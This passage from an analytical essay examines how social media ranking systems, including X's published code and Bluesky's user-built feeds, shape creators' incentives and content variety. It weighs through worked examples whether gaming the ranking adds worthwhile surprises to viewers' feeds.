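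| Most engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Highest quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

The bakers' posts are as good when the feed ranks by engagement as when it ranks by quality, but under engagement ranking their tricks cancel out everything the viewer would have gained. The viewer would be better off with random posts. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this holds whenever all viewers are equally tolerant and a plain post has some value to them. A company that looked only at engagement would not see the problem, because ranking by engagement produces the highest engagement in the table.

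All the bakers' posts now follow one pattern, in which better posts also use more tricks. A viewer who wants an excellent post without a sensational headline won't find one, because it would lose to an equally good post with such a headline. Facebook moved towards the bottom row of the table when its *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016) warned Pages that relied on clickbait headlines to expect less distribution. But a company can't observe quality directly and has to estimate it from sources such as viewer surveys.

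### Costlier tricks and different viewers

Making tricks take more effort lowers the quality of what viewers see, because creators shift effort from quality to tricks. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms may improve quality by publishing how their rankings work, which saves creators the effort of finding out. For example, X released its weights in August 2026.

Openness can give people better posts that they enjoy slightly less. If tricks take the two bakers half as much effort as quality (c = 0.5), openness would raise the average quality seen from 0.14 to 0.67 but lower the viewer's benefit from 0.08 to 0, because the increase in tricks would slightly outweigh the gain in quality.

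The bakers' posts become more varied if viewers differ. Suppose tricks are free again, but half the viewers mind them only half as much (t = 2). In the stable outcome, each baker randomly picks one kind of viewer to aim at each time. Posts for the less tolerant viewers have quality between 0 and 0.5 and tricks between 1 and 1.5. Posts for the more tolerant viewers have quality of at most 0.25 and tricks of 2 or more.

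There are now two styles of post instead of one, but the average quality posted has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.19, because each baker competes mainly for half the audience. A quarter of the time, both bakers aim at the tolerant viewers, and the other viewers find nothing worth opening. When there are many widely different kinds of viewer, quality can fall so far that ranking by engagement produces less engagement than ranking by quality would.

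Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted link between quality and tricks using a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users judged how angry each tweet's author seemed. They used anger as a measure of tricks and the number of favourites as a measure of quality. Angrier tweets had slightly more favourites, with a correlation of 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. For tweets that weren't about politics, the correlations were 0.05 and almost 0.

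This is weak support for the model. Favourites are a form of engagement, so anger could attract them without the tweet being any better.

### Attention as a wage

The bakers in that model can't choose between topics, and topics matter most for supply diversity. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) divides creators and viewers into categories such as news and sport. The quality of a post is its creator's ability times effort. Creators work for attention, and the company decides who gets it. Every post or advertisement uses up some of a viewer's attention, and viewers benefit only from posts in their favourite category.

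The company, which sells advertising, can profit from showing a post to people who don't want it. A larger audience makes the creator work harder, which also benefits the viewers who like the subject. Chen and colleagues call this an attention subsidy.

In an invented example, a baker's effort on a post equals the square root of its audience, the post's quality equals her effort, and viewing it uses attention worth 2.5 to each viewer. She has 100 potential viewers who like bread. If the company shows the post only to them, her effort and the post's quality are both 10, and each viewer gains 7.5, or 750 in all. If the company also shows it to 300 people with no interest in bread, her effort and the post's quality rise to 20. The bread lovers then gain 1,750 and the others lose 750, for a total of 1,000. The company can turn the extra 250 into advertising revenue, because viewers who get more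 out of the feed will put up with more advertisements.

Small subjects do badly under this arrangement. If only four people like a subject, a creator with an ability of 1 makes an effort of 2, which doesn't cover the 2.5 that each viewer spends. The company would show her posts only if her ability were above 1.25, whereas the baker needs only 0.25. Chen and colleagues call this sharp cutoff an attention cliff. A baker with an ability of 0.24 gets no viewers, and one with 0.26 gets all 100 bread lovers. In practice the company can't observe ability, which raises the cutoff further and can drive a niche subject off the platform.

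Unlike the clickbait model, this model assumes that creators choose only how hard to work, with no option to use tricks, and that the company can see how good each post is. Creators cannot switch to a more popular subject, so the range of subjects can shrink only when creators give up. The model also leaves little room for serendipity. Chen and colleagues say that their analysis is essentially unchanged if viewers get something out of posts on other subjects, but only if this is worth less than the attention the posts take.

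### Replying to hostile comments

Real creators care about more than reach. In *Reply, Delete, or Ignore*, Shim and Jhaver (2026) surveyed 584 people who regularly post on social media. They asked each person to imagine a post with about 100 comments, ten of which subtly belittled the creator's identity, such as their gender, race or religion. Participants then rated replying, deleting and ignoring on a scale from 1 to 7.

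| Response | Helps with reach | Protects emotional safety | Helps public image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 4.58 | 3.66 | 4.40 |
| Ignore | 4.23 | 4.65 | 4.20 |
| Delete | 4.05 | 5.03 | 4.50 |

On average, creators thought that replying to hostile comments would bring the most reach and deleting them the least. They also tended to believe that the comments themselves slightly increase how much the software promotes a post.

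But creators who expected more reach from a response were not significantly more likely to say they would choose it, after Shim and Jhaver controlled for expected safety, public image, effort, gender and follower numbers. Expectations about safety and public image did predict the choice. Replying was the response that expected reach came closest to predicting, but the link was only about a third as strong as the link with public image.

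The situation was imaginary, and some people may not want to admit that they would leave abuse in place to get more views. Putting up with hostile comments to gain reach is also much harder on a person than changing the music on a video. Shim and Jhaver cite earlier research in which creators who believed the ranking favours provocation made clickbait and conspiracy videos to suit it.

### Taking up trends on TikTok

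In *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok*, Williams (2023) studied how creators react when they think the ranking has begun to disadvantage them. Williams analysed videos that 11 Black creators, each with more than 10,000 followers, had posted about their experiences. One comedian, who had spent a month working out what succeeded, said the entire algorithm had then changed and it was time to go "back to the drawing board". Some creators tried to recover their reach with trending sounds or popular phrases such as "Girl Dinner".

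If many people respond in this way, videos will share more sounds and phrases. Their subjects may stay as varied, since a comedian and a make-up artist can use the same sound. The study doesn't compare the creators' videos before and after they took up trends, or measure whether the trends restored their reach. Williams found some of the videos by searching for #TikTokGlitch, a tag for complaints about the ranking, so the sample probably overrepresents frustrated creators.

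Other creators in the same study ignored trends and made videos about whatever interested them. One stopped posting because her page no longer reflected who she was.

### Newspapers and a change in the ranking

Few studies measure what people posted before and after a ranking change, and the closest ones are about newspapers. *Platforms as Editors* (Shen, 2025) compared the print and online headlines of the same articles in eleven major US newspapers. It measured a headline's slant by whether Democrats or Republicans in Congress used its phrases more. On average, the online headlines were more slanted.

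On 19 July 2022, Facebook announced that it had changed its ranking to show less political content. Shen examined 3,202 posts from the three weeks before and after. Each extra point of slant in a print headline went with an extra gap of 0.71 between the print and online versions before the announcement, and 0.41 afterwards. The newspapers' posting frequency and tone did not change. Average views per post fell from about 100,000 to 73,000, but the share of viewers who engaged stayed about the same, so a sudden change in readers' tastes is an unlikely explanation.

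The newspapers seem to have written more partisan headlines for Facebook than for print, and to have cut back once they expected such headlines to reach fewer people. However, the measure of slant is crude. A *New York Times* headline about a plan to "Repeal the Affordable Care Act" scored −7.17, while the print version, about "Dismantling the Care Act", scored 0. The effect was smaller over four weeks than over three, so it may have started to fade. The study also can't show whether the supply of news became less varied, because a newspaper's Facebook headlines can move closer to its print headlines without moving closer to other newspapers' headlines.

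Shen also estimated a model of readers, ranking and newspapers. Readers engaged more with posts that matched their politics, but also with posts that departed from an outlet's usual slant, such as a liberal post from Fox News. Outlets seeking reach may therefore sometimes benefit from posting against their usual slant.

Earlier updates to Facebook's ranking, in December 2013 and August 2014, favoured high-quality news and widened the supply of news. Garz and Szucs (2023), in *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, compared what German newspapers posted there with their print editions. The newspapers posted about 30 per cent more news on substantive political issues than they otherwise would have. They also gave more coverage to the Left Party, which they had previously underrepresented, so the viewpoints within each newspaper's posts became less concentrated.

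The two studies suggest that creators respond to the ranking, and that the effect on variety depends on what the ranking rewards. But newspapers employ staff to adapt to the ranking, so they probably respond faster than casual users do.

Evidence about video is less direct. *Conspiracy theories and where to find them on TikTok* (2024) studied a TikTok programme that, from May 2023, paid creators for videos longer than a minute. The payments raised the share of these longer videos in random samples of 10,000 from 0.39 to 1.03 per cent, but the share of conspiracy videos stayed about the same.

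*Modeling Engagement with Brand and Organizational TikTok Videos Using Machine-Assisted Theory-Ensemble Annotation* (2026) found that Estonian brand videos did slightly better if they resembled the typical one, for instance by focusing on people or using humour. Brands that noticed this would have a reason to copy each other, though the study didn't measure whether they did.

### Reasons to specialise

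Some beliefs about the ranking lead creators away from the mainstream. People who use #fyp hope to reach everybody, but several creators Williams studied added tags such as #BlackTikTok and #BlackADHD, hoping the software would show their posts to the people most likely to care.

Whether this is a good strategy may depend on how strictly the software follows its own predictions. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* models creators competing for a limited amount of attention. In its model, creators do best with broadly appealing posts when the ranking often shows posts other than its top prediction, and they specialise when it rarely does.

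For example, suppose ten people like bread and ten like clocks, and each group already has a rival post that scores 0.9 with them and 0 with the other group. A baker can post about bread, scoring 1 with the first group and 0 with the second, or make a video about an old clock in a bakery, scoring 0.7 with both. (The numbers are invented.)

| How the software shares out views | Bread post | Bakery clock video |
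|---|---|---|
| The top score gets every view | 10 | 0 |
| Views are in proportion to scores | 5.3 | 8.8 |

Under a strict ranking, a creator gains nothing from posts that are almost right for everybody. Strict rankings may also discourage people from posting. Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms*, found that ranking purely by relevance pleases users in the short term but makes the pool of content less rich over time. Creators on such a platform might be more specialised but fewer.

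Specialising doesn't necessarily add variety. Four people who each post equally about bread, clocks, dance and poetry supply the same mix as four specialists with one subject each. Variety increases if one of them takes up a subject that nobody else covers, and falls if all four settle on bread. In the simulations of *T-RECS* (2021), creators who adapted to engagement narrowed their output, and two who had started far apart drifted towards each other. But creators narrowed their output even when the software recommended items at random, so the ranking can't be the only cause.

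The clearest large-scale move towards niche subjects happened on YouTube, and advertising caused it. In *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, Kerkhof (2024) studied more than 15,000 German YouTubers and found that letting them put more advertising breaks in their videos reduced mainstream content by about 20 percentage points, as creators turned to niche subjects. A plausible reason is that viewers dislike advertisements and will switch to a similar video with fewer, so a YouTuber who wants to show more of them does better where there are few similar videos. People who post for reach also have a reason to avoid crowded subjects, but the YouTube result doesn't show how many would do so without the extra advertising money.

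## Does gaming the ranking widen or narrow what people see?

A YouTuber who turns to a niche subject adds to what there is to watch. Someone who tags friends or joins an engagement pod is usually trying to reach people who would otherwise miss a post. In their 2015 study of tagging, Savage and colleagues suggested that letting people manipulate the ranking may bring audiences more unwanted content, but also more diverse and unpredictable content. They left this trade-off for later work.

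Whether gaming adds variety is a separate question from whether that variety is worth the nuisance. A poem tagged as dance adds variety to a dance fan's feed even if she hates poetry, so showing that gaming adds variety is much easier than showing that people benefit from it. The full case for tolerating gaming has five premises.

1. Left alone, the ranking narrows what people see.
2. Gamed posts reach people the ranking would have passed over.
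3. Enough of those people are glad to see the posts.
4. This is still true when many people game the ranking.
5. Platforms can't produce the same discoveries in another way.

### How much the ranking narrows a feed

Savage and colleagues wrote that recommendation software tends to filter out opinions, people and things that differ from us. The evidence from TikTok is mixed. Feeds narrowed for automated accounts with fixed interests, but real users moved quickly from topic to topic.

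On X, the ranking seems to have the opposite effect from the one feared in the 2015 study, at least for values. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which 715 randomly selected users took a survey measuring 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism. The researchers then scored the posts in each person's Following and For You feeds against those values. The ranking was more likely to put a post in For You if it clashed with the person's values than if it matched them. People engage more with posts they disagree with, and the software treats that engagement as interest.

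Nature Asia (2026) reports on another study, which found that X's ranking showed more conservative and activist posts and pushed down traditional news outlets. Neither study measured the variety of topics, but both are evidence that ranking doesn't simply give people more of what they already agree with.

However, a post that makes someone angry is rarely a discovery. The first premise is easier to defend as a claim that the ranking leaves out posts people would have been glad to see. This can happen because the software predicts how likely people are to react to a post, while people also care how good the posts they like are.

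Suppose a post about bread has a 50 per cent chance of pleasing a woman who often reads about bread. It is worth 3 to her if it does and −1 if it doesn't, so its average value is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. A post on a subject that is new to her has only a 20 per cent chance of pleasing her, but it is worth 10 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, so its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. (All values here and below are invented.) The post on the new subject is worth more to her on average, but software that ranks posts by the chance of a like shows her the one about bread.

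X gives larger weights to rarer actions, such as following the author, but this corrects for the problem only if delighted people take those actions and the model predicts that they will. That is unlikely for a subject the user has never tried.

### Whether gaming gets a post past the ranking

Some gaming, such as adding #fyp to a post, probably has no effect. The tactics that most clearly reach new people don't rely on the ranking score alone. Tagging a friend can show a poem to that friend's friends, a pod member's comment can show a post to her followers, and Twitter's trending list spread invented hashtags to parts of the network they would not otherwise have reached.

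Tactics that work by raising a post's score are less likely to reach new kinds of people. If the baker gets forty bread lovers to reply to her question, the model has more evidence that bread lovers reply to such posts. The feed may then show her next question to more bread lovers, but their replies give the model no evidence about people who follow dance.

X's trial slot for new posts is a useful test case because it is meant to find posts that the ordinary ranking would miss. In August, according to Antipov, the slot was limited to authors with up to 1,000 followers and to posts less than 24 hours old with few views. By December, Mick reports, the follower limit was 50,000, and a post could get the trial only in its first two hours or first 200 views. Early likes help determine which new post gets the slot. The first and 32nd likes each open another way for strangers to find the post.

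An author can therefore reach strangers by asking 32 friends to like a post at once. But *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that the software lifts only one such post, so the likes mostly replace one newcomer's post with another's. The strangers' feeds become more varied only if the winning post differs more from the rest of the feed than the losing one would have. There is no reason to expect that just because the winning author's friends are better organised.

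### When a surprise is worth the nuisance

The third premise can be turned into a rule. Let s be the value of a welcome surprise to the viewer, c the cost of an unwanted post, and v the value of the post that the gamed one pushed out. If a share p of viewers welcome the gamed post, its average value is

p × s − (1 − p) × c

Gaming pays for the viewers if this is at least v. Rearranging gives

p ≥ (v + c) ÷ (s + c)

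With s = 10 and c = v = 1, the right-hand side is 2 ÷ 11, so viewers as a group gain if more than about 18 per cent of them are glad.

| Value of a welcome surprise (s) | Cost of an unwanted post (c) | Value of the post pushed out (v) | Share who must be glad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 18% |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 40% |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 45% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 2% |

Gaming the ranking can never benefit users if the post it pushes out is worth more to them than the surprise of seeing the gamed one. It benefits them most easily when it displaces something dull, so the quality of the ordinary feed matters as much as the quality of the gamed post. To be worthwhile, a tag that pushes out a stale advertisement has to please far fewer people than one that pushes out news from a user's sister.

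The rule counts only viewers. The person who wrote the gamed post gains a view and the person whose post it displaced loses one, so the gain and loss roughly cancel.

People's experiences can also differ widely even when there is a gain on average. Suppose 100 people see a gamed post in place of one that would have been worth 1 point to each of them. If 20 people gain 10 points each from the gamed post and the other 80 lose 1 point each, the group is better off by 20 points overall. But 80 people are each worse off by 2 points, while 20 are each better off by 9. This is easier to accept if the 20 who benefit are different people each time than if the same 80 people always get posts they dislike.

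Nobody in the 2015 study estimated the share of viewers who were glad to see such posts. The man who met collaborators through tagged spam called those cases rare. If "rare" meant one post in 50, a welcome surprise would have to be worth at least 99 for gaming to leave viewers no worse off overall, with c and v still at 1. It could be worth that much to some people. He called the exceptions "marvelous", and a person might well put up with 49 dull posts to meet a long-term collaborator. But he is looking back on encounters that worked out, and people who met nobody that way have none to describe.

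There is also reason to expect a low share. The ranking system ranked these posts low because it predicted few people would react to them, and its predictions are better than chance. The people who game the ranking are the ones who most want to be seen, and they don't necessarily have the best posts.

An author sometimes has information that the ranking software lacks. The woman who tagged dance followers in a poem chose friends "whose audience will also care". If she was right about even a quarter of them, she was above the 18 per cent threshold. The members of a general pod, who comment on whatever comes next, have no such knowledge. So the case for gaming the ranking is much stronger for a person who picks her audience than for one who buys, trades or begs for a bigger one.

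### When everybody does it

As more users game the ranking, the share of viewers who are glad to see the resulting posts probably falls. The first people to tag friends from other social circles may do so carefully, while later users copy the tactic without that care. Later users are also likely to tag the same popular friends, whose audiences then see many posts from outside their circle instead of one.

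Suppose the first gamed post in someone's feed has a 40 per cent chance of being a welcome surprise, and each later one has 80 per cent of the previous one's chance. With s = 10 and c = v = 1 as before, the feed changes as follows.

| Gamed posts in the feed | Chance that the last one is welcome | Value added by the last one | Total change in the feed's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2.40 | 2.40 |
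| 2 | 32% | 1.52 | 3.92 |
| 3 | 26% | 0.82 | 4.74 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.25 | 4.99 |
| 5 | 16% | −0.20 | 4.79 |
| 10 | 5% | −1.41 | −0.36 |

The viewer does best with four gamed posts, and with ten she is slightly worse off than with none. These numbers favour gaming because they keep the value of the displaced posts at 1. In practice, the first gamed post pushes out the weakest ordinary post, and later gamed posts push out better ones. If the displaced posts were worth 2, the threshold would rise to 27 per cent and only the first two gamed posts would be worth having.

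Nothing limits the number of authors to four. The fifth author gets his view whether or not the viewer enjoys the post, and the harm falls on the viewer and the author whose post he displaced. Crowding caused the same harm in the clickbait model and in the niche book model, when three people boosted the book instead of one.

Gamed posts can also become more alike when many people use the same tactics. *X Opens Algorithm* (Houghton, 2026) advises musicians to post video clips of 30 to 60 seconds, end their posts with a question that offers a choice, and get their keenest fans to comment within 15 minutes. One band that does this may stand out, but if a thousand bands do, a listener's feed fills up with short studio clips captioned with questions about which mix she prefers, though the music may be as varied as before.

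A defender of gaming can answer that platforms already reduce the number of people who do it. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in July 2026 X was using Grok to remove accounts from its creator revenue-sharing programme if they solicited engagement. This gives people who game the ranking for money less reason to do so. X's rising penalty on predicted "not interested" taps similarly discourages posts that are too far from what a viewer wants.

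If such measures removed the worst gamed posts and left the best, viewers would be better off than with either unrestricted gaming or a complete ban. In the table, cutting ten gamed posts down to the first four would raise the total from −0.36 to 4.99. But the X labels target posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and the "not interested" penalty depends on a prediction about the viewer, so neither measures whether viewers were glad to see a post. A crossover poem could escape the labels and still be penalized, because a dance fan's history suggests that she won't care for it.

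### What X's code does for variety

Even if gaming sometimes brings people surprising posts, it is a poor way to do so if the platform can show them the same surprises with less annoyance. X's code contains several rules that affect variety. X wrote in May 2026 that it had eliminated every hand-engineered feature and most hand-written rules, so keeping these rules suggests that the company didn't trust its model to produce a varied feed on its own.

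One rule lowers the score of an author's second and later posts in the same feed. Antipov gives the rule's two settings, a decay of 0.5 and a floor of 0.25, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives the resulting multipliers. The multipliers fit this formula, where n is the number of posts by the same author higher in the feed.

multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ

The first post keeps its whole score, the second keeps 62.5 per cent, the third 43.75 per cent and the fourth about 34 per cent. If the baker has four posts that would each score 0.20, they end up with 0.20, 0.125, 0.0875 and 0.069. Somebody else's post that scores 0.10 would rank above two of them. This rule deals with floods of posts from one person, which gaming tends to cause. But it only makes the authors more varied, so ten different bakers can still fill the feed with bread. Someone who runs several accounts can also get round it. X has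 written a rule that would show only the best-scoring copy when several accounts post the same image, but had not switched it on as of early December, according to Mick.

The discount on posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow makes those accounts harder to discover. A stranger's post keeps 75 per cent of its score, so before the discount it has to score a third higher than a followed account's original post to rank equally. The code also contains a much larger discount on strangers' posts for brand-new users, which is off by default and would fill their feeds almost entirely with accounts they follow.

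Another step picks a set of posts that differ from each other. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* identifies the method as a determinantal point process (DPP), which favours high-scoring items but penalises similar ones. X sets the balance between score and variety at 0.65, on a scale where 0 counts only variety and 1 counts only the score. The step applies to roughly the top 150 posts.

A simpler formula with the same kind of setting shows the effect. Suppose the software has already picked one bread post and must now choose between a second bread post that scores 0.85 and a clock post that scores 0.60. On a scale from 0 to 1, the second bread post's similarity to the first is 0.9, and the clock post's is 0.1.

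bread: 0.65 × 0.85 − 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.24

clock: 0.65 × 0.60 − 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.36

The clock post wins, although its own score is much lower. At a setting of 0.9, the bread post would win by 0.68 to 0.53.

Viewers lose less from re-ordering than from gaming, because the clock post has already done well enough to reach the top 150. For the same reason, re-ordering can't surprise them as much. X finds strangers' posts by looking for ones that match the viewer's own history, so a poem may never become a candidate for a dance fan's feed. Re-ordering can't put it there, but a tag might.

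### Trying out new posts

The trial slot for little-known authors is the closest thing in X's code to the discovery that gaming is supposed to bring. Its advantage over gaming is that the software can stop it.

Suppose X shows each new post to 200 strangers. A poor post pleases 5 per cent of them, and with the values used above, viewers lose 1.45 each on average, or 290 in all. A good post pleases 30 per cent, and viewers gain 1.30 each on average. If X drops the poor posts and shows the good ones to another 10,000 people, those people gain 13,000 from each good post. The trial is then worthwhile even if only one post in 40 is good, because viewers lose only 11,310 in total from the other 39. But an author who promotes a poor post with tags or pods has no reason to stop at 200 viewers.

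The advantage depends on X being able to tell which posts people were glad to see. X records likes and replies, but the Stanford study found that people also engage with posts that offend them, so a trial that promotes whatever gets a reaction could spread provocative posts as readily as enjoyable ones. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes an experimental mode, also off by default, that would choose among new posts by estimating each one's rate of likes and allowing for the uncertainty of the estimate. Likes indicate enjoyment better than replies do, but users can ask their friends for them.

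X's trials are also small. A trial post takes one of the 35 places in a feed, or less than 3 per cent, so the feed is only slightly worse even if every trial post is poor. A person who reads only the first ten posts never sees the trial post.

### Feeds that users run

Letting people choose between rankings is another way to get variety without gaming. Since 2023, Bluesky, which is similar to X and has more than 45 million users, has let anyone build a feed and offer it to others. In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) analysed 88,302 of these feeds and interviewed 24 people who run them and two developers of feed-building tools.

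Most of the feeds collect every post that contains certain words or hashtags. Someone who has never heard of a feed about board games can still appear in it by mentioning the right game. The feed's creator says strangers have joined the group this way, after one of its readers welcomed them. The 2015 participants hoped tagging would lead to similar discovery, but here the people who see the post have asked for posts about board games.

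One art feed shows only work by people with fewer than a set number of followers, so that newcomers don't have to compete with established artists. Readers can add any post to another feed by replying to it with a particular word. This is much like tagging a friend to widen a post's audience, except that everyone who follows the feed knows that these replies add posts.

The feeds can be gamed too. One creator described people who put the ten most popular hashtags on every post to sell things through Amazon links. The creator filters out posts that combine popular hashtags with words typical of spam, and blocks new spam accounts by hand, which takes a second each. A creator who knows the subject can spot posts that don't belong more easily than a company's software can, but only if the creator is still paying attention. In 67.5 per cent of the feeds, the creator wrote none of the most recent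 posts (up to 500).

Most of these feeds have very few users. Bluesky doesn't show who reads a feed, so Zhou and colleagues counted the people who had liked it.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Feeds that at least one person had liked | 49,069 of 88,302 |
| Median number of likes among those feeds | 3 |
| Feeds with more than 1,000 likes | 121 |
| Most likes for a single feed | 50,757 |
| Feeds with no active consumers | 78.8% |

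An active consumer is someone who has liked the feed and engaged with a recent post in it. This measure misses people who only read, so the true figures are higher, but a median of three is still very low.

One reason is that the feeds are hard to find. A creator complained that new users see the same popular feeds as two years earlier, all in English and many about the United States. Another had sent thousands of messages telling fans of a subject that feeds existed. The work is unpaid, and the costs can outgrow donations. One developer's tool hosts thousands of feeds, and donations from about 150 supporters no longer cover its servers. A creator who ran one of the largest news feeds made two or three thousand dollars in a year from advertisements and gave about half of it away.

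Bluesky has also kept an advantage for its own Discover feed, which for a long time was the only one that could learn from clicks and views. The company has begun to share more of this data with people who build feeds. As Zhou and colleagues were finishing their study, a personalised feed called For You became the most liked user-built feed. Many people seem to want a ranking that learns from their behaviour when they can choose, and this is the kind of ranking that people game.

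User-run feeds are therefore good at bringing together people who already share an interest, and they do it with less unwanted content than tagging. They are less good at showing people things they weren't looking for. Someone who follows a dance feed sees dance, and to see poetry she has to think of subscribing to a poetry feed. There are a few exceptions, such as the feed that any reader can add to, but they are small.

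Marketers use the simpler controls on other services. Threads, Meta's rival to X, lets people pin feeds built from keywords, and Instagram and TikTok let them adjust their topics. Houghton (2026), in *Forget 'Subscribe'*, advises musicians to make a 15-second video showing fans how to add the musician's genre to their preferred topics. A fan who follows the video's instructions gets posts she wants and fewer others. She is engaging strategically on the musician's behalf, and her feed becomes narrower.

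### Official tools for reaching new audiences

As an alternative, Savage and colleagues suggested that platforms offer official tools for finding and assessing new audiences. They expected these tools to bring the same trade-off as gaming, with more unwanted posts but also more serendipity.

A tool could improve this trade-off, however, if it tested a post on a sample of its intended audience before delivering it more widely. For example, the poet could ask Facebook to show her poem to 50 randomly chosen dance followers and ask each whether they were glad to have seen it. The poem would go further only if at least nine of them (18 per cent) said yes. If 30 per cent of dance followers would enjoy the poem, it would fail this test about 2 per cent of the time. If only 5 per cent would, it would pass less than once in a thousand tries. The poem would reach people the ranking had passed over.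 An author with 32 helpful friends would have no advantage, because the software picks the judges.

The weak point of such a tool is its reliance on surveys. Many people ignore them, and those who answer may be the ones with the strongest feelings. Some viewers might also game the survey by saying they disliked a poem they had enjoyed, to avoid being shown more like it. Platforms also have little commercial reason to build the tool while they can sell advertisers access to the same audience. Facebook's 2014 test of Pages that tagged each other was fairly similar, but it favoured audiences that already had a lot in common.

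The Stanford researchers built a different kind of tool, a browser extension that re-ranks a person's feed according to the values they say they hold. Ziv Epstein, the study's first author, warned that the tool could produce feeds that do little more than echo personal tastes. The team also suggested rankings that favour posts expressing values shared by people who disagree about other things. Such a ranking might show users unfamiliar people without the hostility, but it would not help a poem that has nothing to do with any disagreement.

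### What people did after X published its ranking

Official tools and variety rules help only if people believe they work. A company that publishes its ranking gives people a reason to believe this, but also shows them how to game the ranking. X's releases in 2026 are the best chance so far to see which effect is stronger.

In January 2026, X published its feed-ranking code without the weights. Engadget's *X's ‘open source’ algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported researchers' view that the release lacked the kind of transparency they would find useful. The missing weights didn't prevent people from planning how to game the ranking. VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026) told companies to get employees to engage with an announcement in its first ten minutes to "artificially spike the velocity signal".

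The August release included the weights, and Hutchinson reported that within four days Business Insider had turned them into a guide to what users should and shouldn't post. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that the company would consider code changes submitted by outsiders. Several Slashdot readers doubted that X runs the published code, and people who doubt this have no reason to give up a folk theory because the code contradicts it.

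The belief that X penalises links persisted after the company said it had dropped the penalty. In late July 2026, Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, and Elon Musk said that X had stopped penalising posts with links more than a year earlier. Kanchwala (2026), in *X Product Head Nikita Bier Confirms Link Penalty Removed*, reported that this surprised creators who were still putting their links in replies. The code that X released two weeks later gave a small positive weight, 0.2, to the chance that a viewer opens an external link. On 28 August, Houghton's guide to that release for musicians still warned that links trigger automatic penalties and advised putting them in the first reply.

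A musician who follows this advice and puts the link in a reply may make it less likely to be seen, because X recommends only original posts to strangers, according to Mick. The belief may still be partly true. People who leave the app to listen to a song don't stay to like or reply to the post, so a model that predicts likes and replies could rank posts with links lower without any rule about links. Neither the company's denial nor the weight settles whether this happens.

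Other advice based on the code would make feeds more varied. Publishing a ranking rule helps both posters and viewers when the rule rewards what viewers want. VentureBeat warned companies that X ranks an account's third, fourth and fifth posts lower, and told them to space out their announcements. A company that follows this advice is gaming the ranking in the broad sense, but its followers see less repetition. Mick tells his readers that none of X's 31 scores depends on stacked hashtags, so people who believe him can leave them out.

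Publishing a ranking rule does more harm when the rule depends on something friends can supply, such as likes. The weights are hard to exploit because they multiply predictions about each viewer, but the 32nd like and the two-hour limit on the trial slot are exact targets. X could keep the rule public and make it harder to exploit by randomly choosing the number of likes required for each post, though authors with the most friends would still have the best chance.

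X's changes suggest that it expects people to use what it publishes. Mick found that the December code names a check for "copy link bait", meaning posts that ask people to copy the link, one of the two most heavily weighted actions. X has also written labels for quick replies to strangers and for machine-written replies under big accounts. These changes show what X is guarding against, but not how many people were doing it or whether they did it more after August. The marketing guides have the same limitation, since none reports how many people took its advice.

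X also keeps changing its ranking. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported another change on 20 October. Each change makes some published advice obsolete, which frustrates people who game the feed, and someone who corrected a false belief about the ranking in August may be wrong again by December.
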